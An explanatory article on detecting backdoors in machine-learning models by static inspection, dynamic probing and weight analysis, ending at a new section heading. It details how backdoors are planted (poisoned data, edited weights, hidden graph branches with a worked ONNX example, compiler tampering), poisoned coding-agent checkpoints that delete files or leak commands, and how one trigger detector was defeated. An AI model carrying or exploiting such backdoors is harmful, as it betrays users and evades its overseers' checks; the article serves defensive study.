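# Detecting backdoors in machine-learning models by combining static inspection, dynamic probing and formal verification

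## What is a backdoor, and what can someone checking a finished model see?

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour, planted by an attacker, that appears only when the input contains a trigger, which is a pattern, phrase or other condition the attacker chose in advance. On all other inputs the model behaves as its users expect. Some authors call a backdoor a trojan, and a model without one is a clean model. The problem has grown as more organisations use models made by others. Few train a large model from scratch. The rest download one from a public repository, buy one from a vendor, or adapt one that a third party has already adapted, and then have to decide whether to trust it.

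There are three broad ways to check a model for backdoors. Static inspection means examining the model's structure or stored numbers without running it. Dynamic probing means running the model on chosen inputs to try to set off the hidden behaviour. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the model has a stated property for every input in a defined set, for instance that no patch of a certain size can change its answer. Each method misses backdoors that another may catch, so there is interest in combining them.

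### The stop sign

In the standard example, *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a neural network to find US traffic signs in photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. To simulate an attack, they copied pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each sign, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. They then added the copies to the training set and trained the same network on it.

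The network without the backdoor classified 90.0% of normal signs correctly, and the backdoored one 89.3%. The backdoored network labelled 90.3% of the stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it shows that the trigger can be a physical object.

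A yellow square slightly lowers the accuracy of even an honestly trained network. In a companion experiment, where the planted behaviour was to give any wrong label, the honestly trained network classified 82.0% of the signs with squares correctly, while the backdoored network managed 1.3%. An adversarial example is an input that exploits a flaw nobody intended. A backdoor differs because somebody planted the flaw and knows exactly how to trigger it.

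Gu and colleagues imagine a customer who keeps back some labelled pictures and accepts the model if its accuracy on them clears a target. This test cannot expose the backdoor, because none of those pictures has a yellow square on it. The backdoor did leave a faint trace in the detailed figures, where accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but an improvement on warning signs masked most of the drop in the average. A customer who has paid someone else to train the network also has no honest network to compare it with. When the trigger was a picture of a flower instead of a square, the backdoored network's average accuracy was 90.2%, slightly higher than the honest one's.

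In language models, the trigger is often a phrase. Microsoft (2026) describes such a backdoor as a learned instruction to carry out the attacker's task when the phrase appears in the input.

### Where a backdoor gets in, and what it leaves behind

A finished model has two parts. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers set during training. The computational graph is the network of operations that uses those numbers to turn an input into an output. Before the model runs on a particular machine, software usually converts the graph into a lower-level form, called an intermediate representation, and then compiles it. An attacker can interfere with the training data, the weights, the graph or the conversion, and each kind of interference leaves evidence in a different place.

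When an attacker poisons the training data, training itself puts the backdoor in the weights, so the attacker never has to touch the finished file. Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in a late layer of their traffic-sign network that fired if and only if the trigger was in the picture. In a simpler network for handwritten digits, they also found filters in the first layer that specialised in recognising the trigger, but they could see none in the traffic-sign network. The location of the trace therefore varies between networks. They found the traffic-sign neurons by comparing the network's activity on pictures with and without the trigger, which someone who does not know the trigger cannot do.

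Retraining part of the model does not reliably remove such a trace. When Gu and colleagues adapted the backdoored US network to Swedish signs by retraining only its last layers, the same neurons kept firing. The new network correctly classified 74.9% of normal Swedish signs and 61.6% of signs with the trigger.

An attacker who can write to a model's stored file can add a backdoor by editing the weights directly, without any training. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports backdooring a capable agent model by changing fewer than ten neurons. According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), such implants tend to make large changes to a few weight vectors, whereas legitimate fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a new job) changes weights broadly. Pogorelec adds that an attacker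 could gain the necessary access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company's own models are exposed as well as the ones it downloads. Microsoft had seen no attacker use the technique.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in the graph without changing the weights, by adding a branch that detects the trigger and overrides the normal output. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) surveys these attacks and stresses how well they survive repair. It cites an experiment in which Langford and colleagues erased every weight in a network with a malicious branch and retrained it on clean images. The backdoor still worked more than 96% of the time, while a BadNets-type backdoor worked less than 2% of the time after the same treatment. The attack leaves extra operations in the graph, which anyone who can read the graph can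 in principle see, provided they can tell which operations belong there.

Childress and colleagues classify attacks on conversion and compilation as another kind of graph tampering. It is useful for a checker to treat them separately because the evidence appears later. The source code and trained weights are clean, and a compromised tool inserts the extra logic when it exports the model to a format such as ONNX, a common intermediate representation, or compiles the exported model. In one attack that their survey describes, called ImpNet, the model's accuracy on normal inputs does not change, and finding the trigger requires reverse-engineering the compiled machine code. Inspecting the model as it was before the tampered step will not reveal the backdoor, because it has not yet been inserted.

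### What the checker has to work with

Someone checking a finished model usually knows less about it than the researchers in these experiments did. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, concentrated on models that had already been trained, according to its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Organisations that acquire models from vendors or open repositories can often see little or nothing of the data and process used to train them.

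A checker who doesn't have the training data can't search it for mislabelled stop signs. They also can't remove the suspicious examples, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two models' behaviour.

A trusted clean copy of the model would make up for much of this, because the checker could subtract one set of weights from the other, or compare the two graphs, to see what had changed. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, as saying that frontier AI agents can spot anomalous edits to weights if asked to look, but that reliable detection needs the original weights. Often the checker has no clean copy and can only judge whether the model looks odd in itself.

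Even when a third party declares its base model, the public model it says it started from, comparing the two files has limited value. The difference between them also includes every legitimate change, and the backdoor may already be in the base model. The rule of thumb about large changes to a few vectors applies to backdoors made by editing weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data would presumably change the weights broadly, so the rule would miss a backdoor introduced that way.

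Sometimes the checker has no access to the weights, because the model runs on a vendor's servers and customers can only send inputs and read outputs. That rules out static inspection and, for practical purposes, formal verification, since both need the model itself. It also rules out the usual forms of trigger inversion, a kind of dynamic probing that uses optimisation to reconstruct a possible trigger and normally needs the weights to direct the search. The checker is left to guess triggers. If the trigger is a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion candidates, and trying them all at a thousand per second would take about four thousand years.

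### Poisoned checkpoints in coding agents

For most of the past decade, the worst result of these attacks was a wrong label or an offensive sentence. A backdoor in a coding agent can do more damage, because the agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands on its user's computer. In *Kerkoporta* (November 2026), Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Northeastern University and Microsoft produced poisoned checkpoints from two open models small enough to run on ordinary hardware. Checkpoints are saved copies of a model's weights, which people often share on public repositories. When the trigger appeared in something the agent read while working, the model issued the attacker's command and the surrounding software executed it. Depending on the version, the command deleted the user's working files, leaked every command typed afterwards, or opened the machine to remote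 control.

In the strongest result, the attack succeeded in 96.2% of trials on a checkpoint with 4 billion parameters. That checkpoint scored higher than the clean original on a benchmark of terminal tasks (35.6% against 31.0%) and slightly lower on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix (40.9% against 42.9%), so a user comparing scores would have had some reason to prefer it. The backdoor was less well hidden in the 9-billion-parameter model, which scored 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified against 54.3% for the original. Most of that gap came from runs that hit the time limit, though, and a buyer might well put it down to slowness. Without the trigger, the models never issued the command in eleven of twelve configurations, and issued it in 5% of trials in the twelfth.

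Syros and colleagues also made a version whose backdoor worked only inside one agent program. With the trigger present, the larger model issued and completed the attack in 95.0% of trials in that program and in none in a different program. Anyone who tried the trigger on that model only in the second program would probably have seen no attack succeed, although the model issued the attack command there in 2% of trials without the trigger.

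These are laboratory attacks, so they are not evidence of how many poisoned checkpoints are in circulation. But they make it hard to take reassurance from good benchmark scores. Writing for Microsoft's security teams the same month, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (2026) that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. Syros and colleagues note that there is no established way to certify that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors.

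### How to score a detector

A detector takes a model and returns either a verdict on whether it has a backdoor or the probability that it does. Researchers evaluate detectors by running them on models already known to be clean or backdoored.

The true-positive rate is the share of backdoored models that a detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean models that it flags. AI News reports a test in which Microsoft's researchers ran a scanner on language models, some of them backdoored to produce a fixed output when triggered. It flagged 36 of 41 backdoored models, a true-positive rate of about 88%, and none of 13 clean ones, a false-positive rate of zero. But with only 13 clean models, a detector that wrongly flags one clean model in five on average would still flag none of them about one time in 18. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 1,000 false alarms to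 investigate across 100,000 clean models.

Both rates depend on how high a probability has to be before it counts as an alarm. Suppose a detector examines two backdoored models and three clean ones, and gives these answers:

| Model | Actual status | Detector's probability of a backdoor | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | backdoored | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| B | clean | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| C | backdoored | 0.4 | 0.92 |
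| D | clean | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| E | clean | 0.1 | 0.11 |

With the alarm set at 0.5, the detector flags A and B, so its true-positive rate is 50% and its false-positive rate is 33%. At 0.3 it also flags C, and the rates become 100% and 33%. At 0.7 it flags only A, and the rates are 50% and 0%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the alarm level moves, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the table's six such pairs, the exception being C, which scores lower than B, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

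ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while cross-entropy loss depends on the probabilities themselves. If the detector gives a probability *p* that a model has a backdoor, the loss is −ln *p* when the model does have one and −ln(1 − *p*) when it is clean. The detector's overall loss is the average across the models, and a lower loss is better. For the table it is 0.45, while a detector that gave every model a probability of 0.5 would get 0.69. Confident errors raise the loss the most. If the detector had given the clean model B a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.6, the order of the five models and the ROC-AUC would be the same, but the loss would rise to 0.71, slightly worse than giving every model 0.5.

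## What can be found by inspecting a model without running it?

Static inspection can check a model's computational graph for operations that the design does not call for, and its weights for unusual numbers left by training or editing. A thorough checker does both, because a backdoor in one can leave no trace in the other. Poisoned training data changes the weights but not the graph. Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, showed that a backdoor in the graph can leave the weights unchanged. They added trigger-detecting branches to the definition of an image classifier and trained it, then trained the original definition from the same random seed. The two sets of weights were identical bit for bit, so no analysis of the weights could have told the models apart.

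Discarding a network's supplied weights and retraining it does not remove a malicious branch, so a buyer who retrains still needs to inspect the graph. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compared three attacks on the same image network, using poisoned training data, hand-edited weights and an extra branch. The researchers reset all the weights and retrained on photographs of twelve celebrities, 50 times for each attack. Afterwards, the trigger affected the networks attacked through poisoned data or edited weights no more than it affected an unattacked network. In the network with the extra branch, the trigger cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of random guessing.

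The survey by Childress and colleagues credits Langford and colleagues with the retraining result mentioned earlier (96.2% attack success for a malicious branch, under 2% for a weight backdoor), but the 2024 version of the Langford paper does not contain those figures. It reports 100% success for twelve kinds of branch on CIFAR-10, a much smaller dataset, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. Both papers support the general result, but it is safer to attribute the 96.2% figure to the survey.

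### Checking the graph

The checker starts from the exported file, for instance in ONNX format, because the file lists every operation and shows where each one gets its input, regardless of the variable names in the source code. Source code is easier to disguise. In one backdoor that Langford and colleagues wrote, the code seemed to use a single variable x throughout, but some of the x's were Cyrillic and Coptic lookalikes that stood for different data.

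Take an invented traffic-sign classifier whose design has five operations. A convolution (Conv) looks for local patterns in the picture, Relu replaces negative numbers with zero, GlobalAveragePool and Flatten condense the result, and Gemm, a matrix multiplication, turns it into one score for each kind of sign. The sign with the highest score is the answer. When the checker parses the file, it turns out to have ten operations:

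| Operation | Takes its input from | In the design? |
|---|---|---|
| Conv | the picture | yes |
| Relu (1) | Conv | yes |
| GlobalAveragePool | Relu (1) | yes |
| Flatten | GlobalAveragePool | yes |
| Gemm | Flatten | yes |
| Slice | the picture | no |
| Sub | Slice | no |
| Relu (2) | Sub | no |
| Mul | Relu (2) | no |
| Add | Gemm and Mul | no |

Slice picks out the brightness of the top-left pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sub subtracts 0.99, the second Relu turns any negative result into zero, Mul multiplies by 10,000, and Add adds the product to the score for speed-limit signs. If the pixel's brightness is 0.6, the branch computes 0.6 − 0.99 = −0.39, which becomes 0, and the scores do not change. If the pixel is pure white, the branch computes 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 and adds 100 to the speed-limit score. If the scores without the branch range from about −10 to 10, this is enough to make the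 model classify any picture as a speed-limit sign. A real attacker would choose a rarer trigger than one white pixel, but the branch would have the same parts.

The checker then compares the operations with an allowed list. If the list contains only the five operations that the design needs, the checker rejects Slice, Sub, Mul and Add. But a company that accepts many kinds of model has to allow all four, because ordinary models use them too. Listing forbidden combinations does not help much either. Langford and colleagues searched for ways to build a NAND gate, from which any logical rule can be assembled, out of standard operations that have no weights. With four operations, they found 1,067 exact constructions and 7,709 nearly exact ones. An allowed list therefore works best for an organisation whose models all share a few designs.

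Comparing the whole graph with the intended design reveals more because it includes the connections between operations. In the example, it exposes the second Relu, which no list of permitted operations would catch. However, a reliable copy of the design is hard to find. Langford and colleagues point out that PyTorch's model hub has a version of ResNet18, a standard image network, that differs from both the one in the original paper and a popular community version. Those differences are not malicious, so a mismatch alone is weak evidence of a backdoor.

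The last step is to trace each branch that the comparison could not explain, from where it reads data to where it rejoins the model. Bober-Irizar and colleagues argue that a branch can reliably survive retraining only if it has a path from input to output with no trainable weights, since training could otherwise learn to cancel it. They suggest rejecting any graph with such a path. This test would reject the example graph because of its path from Slice to Add. They also suggest computing the range of values each component can output, a technique from formal verification.

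The rule about paths from the input is too narrow. Langford and colleagues built a backdoor that reads only the model's final class scores and fires when a picture shares features with three particular classes. They advise tracing any data that an attacker could interpret without knowing the weights, which means the raw input, the output, and the results of any layers that training leaves fixed. They argue that the rest of the network doesn't need tracing, because an attacker who writes the design before training cannot predict what the values inside it will mean. That argument does not cover an attacker who edits a finished model, because that attacker knows the weights and could attach a branch anywhere.

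Harmless graphs can also resemble backdoored ones. According to Langford and colleagues, part of YOLOv5, a widely used object detector, looks a lot like a backdoor, and some legitimate activation functions chain together several operations that have no weights. Inspectors can also miss a backdoor because of the tool they use to view the graph. The popular program torchviz draws only the components that have trainable parameters, so it leaves out most malicious branches.

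### Can people spot the extra part?

In a user study by Langford and colleagues, eleven people from one university computer science department looked for backdoors in model definitions. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate, and five were doctoral candidates. The researchers told them that the models might contain backdoors and gave them two minutes for each definition. Adding up the results for each model gives 11 correct identifications in 30 viewings of backdoored models, or 37%, although the paper's own total is 10. Childress and colleagues misreport the 37% as the share of professional reviewers who noticed an inserted branch.

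Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct identifications. They also suspected clean models in 10 of 25 viewings. Standard code for downloading weights was among the things that worried them most. In another part of the study, where nobody had mentioned backdoors, participants preferred the backdoored model in 12 of 36 comparisons with a clean one, mostly for reasons such as familiarity and coding style.

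Langford and colleagues call the results anecdotal, and reading source code for two minutes is a much weaker check than comparing an exported graph with its design. Still, the study suggests that a quick code review offers little protection. In January 2024, the researchers also tested two chatbots on six backdoored definitions. Google's Bard identified about half and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 almost none, but both are too old to indicate what current models could do. Automated graph scanning is already in use, for instance in Protect AI's scans of a public repository.

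### Checking again after conversion and compilation

An attacker can later add a backdoor to a graph that matches its design. In October 2024, the security company HiddenLayer announced ShadowLogic, a method for editing the graph of a model that someone else has trained (HiddenLayer, 2024). In one demonstration, the company added a branch to the graph in an image classifier's ONNX file to check for pure red pixels. The altered model classified pictures of dogs, binoculars and geysers as "tench", a kind of fish, when they had a red square in the corner. Without the square, it gave the same answers as the original model on the pictures the company tried.

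Someone who compared only the source code with the design would have approved this model. Converting the model to another format later does not remove the branch. When HiddenLayer converted an altered ONNX model to TensorRT, a format for Nvidia's graphics processors, the backdoor still worked.

ImpNet, the compilation attack described earlier, leaves even the ONNX file clean. Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues conclude in *ImpNet* that some backdoors, including theirs, can be reliably detected only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

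The checker therefore has to repeat the comparison at each step: the source code against the design, the exported graph against the source code, and the compiled program against the exported graph. The later comparisons are harder because compilers rearrange the graph to make it faster. In the traffic-sign example, a compiler might merge Conv and the first Relu into one operation, and the checker could no longer match the two lists line by line. Langford and colleagues recommend inspecting the compiled graph after all such optimisation, though they acknowledge that optimisation makes this harder. A checker with a trusted copy of the compiler can avoid some of this difficulty by recompiling the approved graph and comparing the two compiled programs, assuming the trusted copy is clean.

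### What weights can reveal

A backdoor in the weights adds no operations, so the checker has to decide whether the weights look abnormal. TrojAI, the US intelligence programme, funded several attempts to do this. According to Reese and colleagues, its teams computed statistics from the weights, trained networks to extract features that do not depend on irrelevant differences between models, and trained linear classifiers on the weights.

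A detector based on weight statistics reduces each layer to a few summary numbers, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest value, and looks for models whose summaries are unusual. This discards a lot of detail. A classifier that reads the individual weights keeps more of it, but the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections to the next layer, changes the order of the weights but not the model's behaviour. If one model has the weights 0.9, −0.2 and 0.1 in some layer, and another has 0.1, 0.9 and −0.2, a classifier that compares them position by position treats the models as different. Sorting each tensor (a block of weights) turns both into −0.2, 0.1 and 0.9, but loses track of which neuron each weight belongs to.

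A linear classifier then multiplies each of these numbers by a coefficient and adds the results, and a high total counts as evidence of a backdoor. The classifier learns the coefficients from models already known to be clean or backdoored. Subtracting the weights of a clean reference model first often helps. Suppose a weight is 0.500 in the reference, harmless fine-tuning moves it by about 0.001, and a backdoor moves it to 0.510. Among weights that range from −1 to 1, 0.510 is unremarkable, but after the subtraction the change is ten times the normal size. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites work by Huster and colleagues that combines this kind of subtraction with linear classifiers. It also warns that a model with spare capacity may hide poisoning well enough to escape detection.

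Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the checker has a reference set of models. It works much worse on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The reference set is also hard to obtain, because somebody has to build or collect models that resemble the one under examination.

A more recent method for image classifiers, DFBScanner, avoids some of this by examining only the last layer (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*). For each class, that layer has a list of weights *w* and a single number *b*, the bias. It receives a list of features *f* from the earlier layers and gives each class the score *w*·*f* + *b*. For a backdoor to work, the attacker's target class must outscore all the others whenever the trigger is present. During training, each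 poisoned picture therefore pushes the target's *w* in the direction of (1 − *p*)*f* and its *b* upwards in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model currently gives the target. For the same features, the push is nine times as strong at *p* = 0.1 as at *p* = 0.9.

A backdoor tends to leave its target class with abnormal parameters, but the abnormality takes different forms. Yu and colleagues found that some backdoors raised the target's average weight and others mainly its bias, while in some models only the tail of the distribution looked odd. DFBScanner therefore computes several indicators for each class and compares their pattern with the normal pattern for clean models. On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 network designs and 20 kinds of trigger, it had a true-positive rate of 97.17% and a false-positive rate of 0.95%. It took about a millisecond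 per model, not counting loading time.

These results are strong for image classifiers, but they do not carry over directly to language models, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and may have no single target class. DFBScanner would also miss the backdoor in the traffic-sign example above, because the malicious branch there bypasses the last layer's weights.

### Fine-tuned models and LoRA adapters

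Most shared language models are fine-tuned versions of a few public base models, so a checker can often subtract the base model's weights and study only the change. A LoRA adapter needs no subtraction because it already stores the change to each weight matrix it modifies, as the product of two much thinner matrices. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 8 stores 16,000 numbers instead of a million. A checker can then measure, for instance, how much of the change lies along one or two dominant directions.

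PEFTGuard, as Yu and colleagues describe it, trains a classifier on examples of clean and backdoored models to tell them apart. According to Khilar's review, detectors that read only an adapter's parameters have reached a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00. But they need many labelled examples. Khilar describes one by Merenciano and colleagues that used 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Khilar also cites a test in which the ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, and the alarm thresholds that suited one size did not suit the other. At 0.65, a backdoored adapter scores below a clean one about a third of the time.

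A classifier of this kind also returns only a label or a score. If it flags an adapter, the checker still does not know the trigger or what the backdoor does, and has no easy way to confirm the alarm.

### Naming the trigger

Khilar's method tries to recover part of the trigger phrase from the weights. It needs the suspect model, its base, and about five ordinary clean fine-tunes of the same base, but no backdoored examples. It never runs the suspect model, but it runs the trusted base model once to record the representation of each vocabulary token as it reaches each early layer.

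Let Δ*W* be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect model and the same matrix in a clean reference model, and let *x*(*k*) be the representation of token *k* when it reaches that matrix. The length of the vector Δ*W* *x*(*k*) measures how strongly fine-tuning has changed the model's response to that token. Averaging this length over the matrices at one place in the network gives a raw score σ(*k*). A token that the model has learned to detect should have a high score.

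The raw scores are nearly useless on their own, because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to change its response to the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each raw score σ(*k*) to a standard score, *z*(*k*) = (σ(*k*) − μ(*k*)) / *s*(*k*), where μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the average and standard deviation of that token's score among clean fine-tunes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" has a raw score of 9.0 and "ledger" has 3.0. If "the" averages 8.8 among clean fine-tunes, with a standard deviation of 0.4, its standard score is only 0.5. If "ledger" averages 1.5, with a standard deviation of 0.25, its standard score is 6. The method takes each token's highest standard score across the early layers and reports the token with the highest result, ignoring punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters.

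In one experiment, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. After fixing the procedure, Khilar applied it to 14 ordinary backdoored models built from SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. In all 14, the top candidate was part of the trigger. In a smaller comparison, the method recovered the trigger in all three cases with the standard scores and in none without them.

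The 14 models cover only six different phrases, since Khilar trained several models on each phrase from different random starting points. All of them learned the same artificial task of answering questions about capital cities and agreeing with the user's wrong suggestion when the trigger appeared. The models in the main tests had at most about half a billion parameters, and Khilar calls larger models the paper's most important open question.

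Khilar also tried to defeat the method. Some attacks had little effect. When the attacker left the first six layers untouched, the method still named part of the trigger in 12 of 14 models, because it also reads a few layers beyond those. When the attacker left the first thirteen layers untouched in training and then filled them with other changes, recovery fell to 0 of 16. Random noise of a normal size was enough, and the backdoors hidden with noise worked every time. The most serious attack added the detector's score for the trigger to the training objective as a penalty, so that training lowered that score. In tests on two phrases at four penalty strengths, the method never named the trigger, while the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy on normal questions did not change.

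In all eight of those last models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one place in the network, but another token had a higher score elsewhere. A detector that listed the top token from each place would have included the trigger. The checker would then have about ten candidates to follow up for every model, and Khilar did not measure how many false alarms this would cause.

Even a correctly identified trigger needs follow-up. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time, so the method detects a side effect of learning the trigger rather than the mechanism that carries out the attack. In another model, later training had destroyed the backdoor, yet the method still ranked the trigger first. The natural next step is to run the suspect model in a safe environment with the recovered word, and likely completions of it,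 in the input.

Khilar also used the scores to decide whether a model had a backdoor at all. The original version flagged two of six clean models, both of which Khilar had trained at an unusually low learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes to a standard size removed both false alarms, and the rescaled version missed no backdoors in that test. A real supplier may well train differently from the checker, and six clean models are too few to show how often that would cause false alarms.

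### Language models as readers of weight changes

A checker needs to know whether someone asked for a change in a model's behaviour. For example, if a company pays a supplier to move its code to a new internal domain, the updated model should write different web addresses. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tested whether a large language model could distinguish requested changes from unrequested ones using a summary of the weights.

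Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small open model, to write code. In the backdoored versions, a trigger phrase made the model write code that sent requests to a different host, such as one ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test". A fixed script subtracted the base model's weights from the fine-tuned ones, found the tokens the change affected most, and printed 80 rows of results on one page. One row from a backdoored model showed that the change raised the score of "invalid" where the model was about to write "test", and that none of 22 clean fine-tunes did the same. The language model received this page, six example tasks, and a brief on what the fine-tuning was supposed to do.

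It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and described the change correctly in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false-positive rate of 2.2%. When Bulut deleted the rows that revealed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, but it still flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were deleted. This is good evidence that its verdicts depended on the rows that revealed the backdoor. When the brief said that the new host was intentional, it flagged only one.

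The script that prepares the page may account for most of the method's accuracy. A short set of fixed rules applied to the same page achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models that it should and should not flag) of 88.8%, against 92.8% for the language model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Detection also varied by type of backdoor. The language model found 14 of 16 backdoors that redirected requests to ".localhost", 11 of 16 that used a look-alike domain, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed a single character of the host name. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about the method. In a small trial on a larger model, with a billion parameters, the method flagged all 9 backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones.

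An earlier experiment by Bulut shows how much a clean counterpart helps. A language model that could analyse the weights with code it wrote received 17 pairs of fine-tunes, one clean and one backdoored, and picked the backdoored one every time. When it had to judge each model alone, as buyers nearly always must, it flagged only 2 of the 17 backdoored ones.

Given the weight summary, the language model flagged none of the 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. Bulut then replaced the summary with the results of a test that takes little compute. The test runs the base and fine-tuned models on the six example tasks and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. With that list, the same language model flagged 41 of the 48 adapters and 46 of the 47 fully fine-tuned models.

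## What can be found by running a model on chosen inputs?

Bulut's test of outputs worked with six ordinary tasks because Bulut could compare the outputs with the base model's. Without a clean model, a checker who runs a suspect model usually has to find an input that sets off the backdoor.

The simplest approach is to try inputs at random. Suppose a checker generates a million prompts of 100 tokens each, drawing every token at random from the 30,522 in the vocabulary of BERT, an early language model from Google. The number of prompts that contain the trigger falls steeply with the trigger's length:

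| Length of trigger | Possible triggers | Average number of prompts containing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 30,522 | about 3,300 |
| 2 tokens | 932 million | 0.1 |
| 3 tokens | 28 trillion | 0.000003 |

Among a million random prompts, a one-token trigger appears thousands of times, but a three-token trigger has only about one chance in 290,000 of appearing at all. According to Reese and colleagues, the triggers in TrojAI's test of large language models were 5 to 20 words long. Prompts that resemble real use improve the odds only if the attacker chose a phrase that people actually use, which a careful attacker would avoid. The checker also has to notice the one strange answer among a million. More practical methods use the model's answers to guide the search, or look for side effects that appear even without the trigger.

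### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion starts with a guess at the trigger and improves it step by step. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) describes an influential version for image classifiers. Its premise is that a small sticker is enough to make a backdoored model classify every picture as, for example, a speed-limit sign, while a clean model would require a large change. The checker can therefore search for the smallest change that moves all pictures into each class, and see whether one class needs a much smaller change than the others.

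The search has to find a pattern and a mask. The pattern gives each pixel a colour, and the mask gives it a number *m* between 0 and 1 that sets how much of that colour shows. If *x* is the original value of a pixel and Δ is the pattern's value, the altered value is (1 − *m*)*x* + *m*Δ. With *x* = 0.2 and Δ = 1, a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel at 0.2, a value of 1 replaces it with 1, and a value of 0.5 gives 0.6. Because *m* can take any value between 0 and 1, the search can adjust the mask gradually.

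For a given target class, the search tries to minimise

cross-entropy loss for the target class + λ × (sum of the mask values)

over a set of clean pictures. The cross-entropy here scores the classifier's answers, not a detector's. It falls as the model gives the target class a higher probability. The other term falls as the mask shrinks, and λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too small, the search can simply paint a speed-limit sign over the whole picture. If it is too large, the mask shrinks to nothing and the model's answers don't change. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that the final trigger works on more than 99% of the pictures. At each step, the search uses gradients, which show how the loss would respond to a small change in each mask and pattern value. Computing them requires access to the model's weights.

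The checker doesn't know which class the attacker chose, so the search has to run once for every class. Suppose that a ten-class model produces masks of these sizes (the numbers are invented):

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 55 | 70 | 58 | 12 | 66 | 74 | 60 | 52 | 68 |

The median size is 61. The distances from the median are 1, 6, 9, 3, 49, 5, 13, 1, 9 and 7, and their median is 6.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies this by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a bell curve, and gets 9.6. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 9.6. Class 4 has an index of 49/9.6, or 5.1. A class is abnormal if its index is above 2 and its mask is unusually small, so the checker concludes that the model has a backdoor leading to class 4. The mask and pattern for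 that class also show roughly what the trigger may look like.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and six clean ones. All the backdoored models had an index above 3, and all the clean ones were below 2. But in a model that recognised 1,283 faces, the method flagged 23 harmless classes along with the real target. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures but did not always resemble the originals, so a reconstruction can confirm that a backdoor exists without showing what trigger the attacker uses. In one face-recognition model, the original trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the reconstruction had a size of 311 and appeared in a different part of the picture.

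Repeating the search for every class is slow. Scanning the model with 1,283 faces took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor, or 1.3 hours when the researchers stopped most of the searches early. They report that a full scan of more complicated models could take up to 17 days.

Neural Cleanse also assumes a small trigger that sends every picture to the same class. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) reports results, compiled largely from earlier work, in which Neural Cleanse found 75% to 100% of backdoors of that kind, depending on the dataset, with no false positives. When the patch worked only on pictures from one class, it found 0% to 23%. If the attacker gives every class its own target, many of the masks may be small, and none is an outlier. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on a wider mix of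 attacks. On three of the four datasets, Neural Cleanse had a true-positive rate of 53% to 61%, with false-positive rates of 13% to 18%. The developers of rival methods produced these comparisons, but the weaknesses follow from Neural Cleanse's assumptions.

### Searching with only the model's outputs

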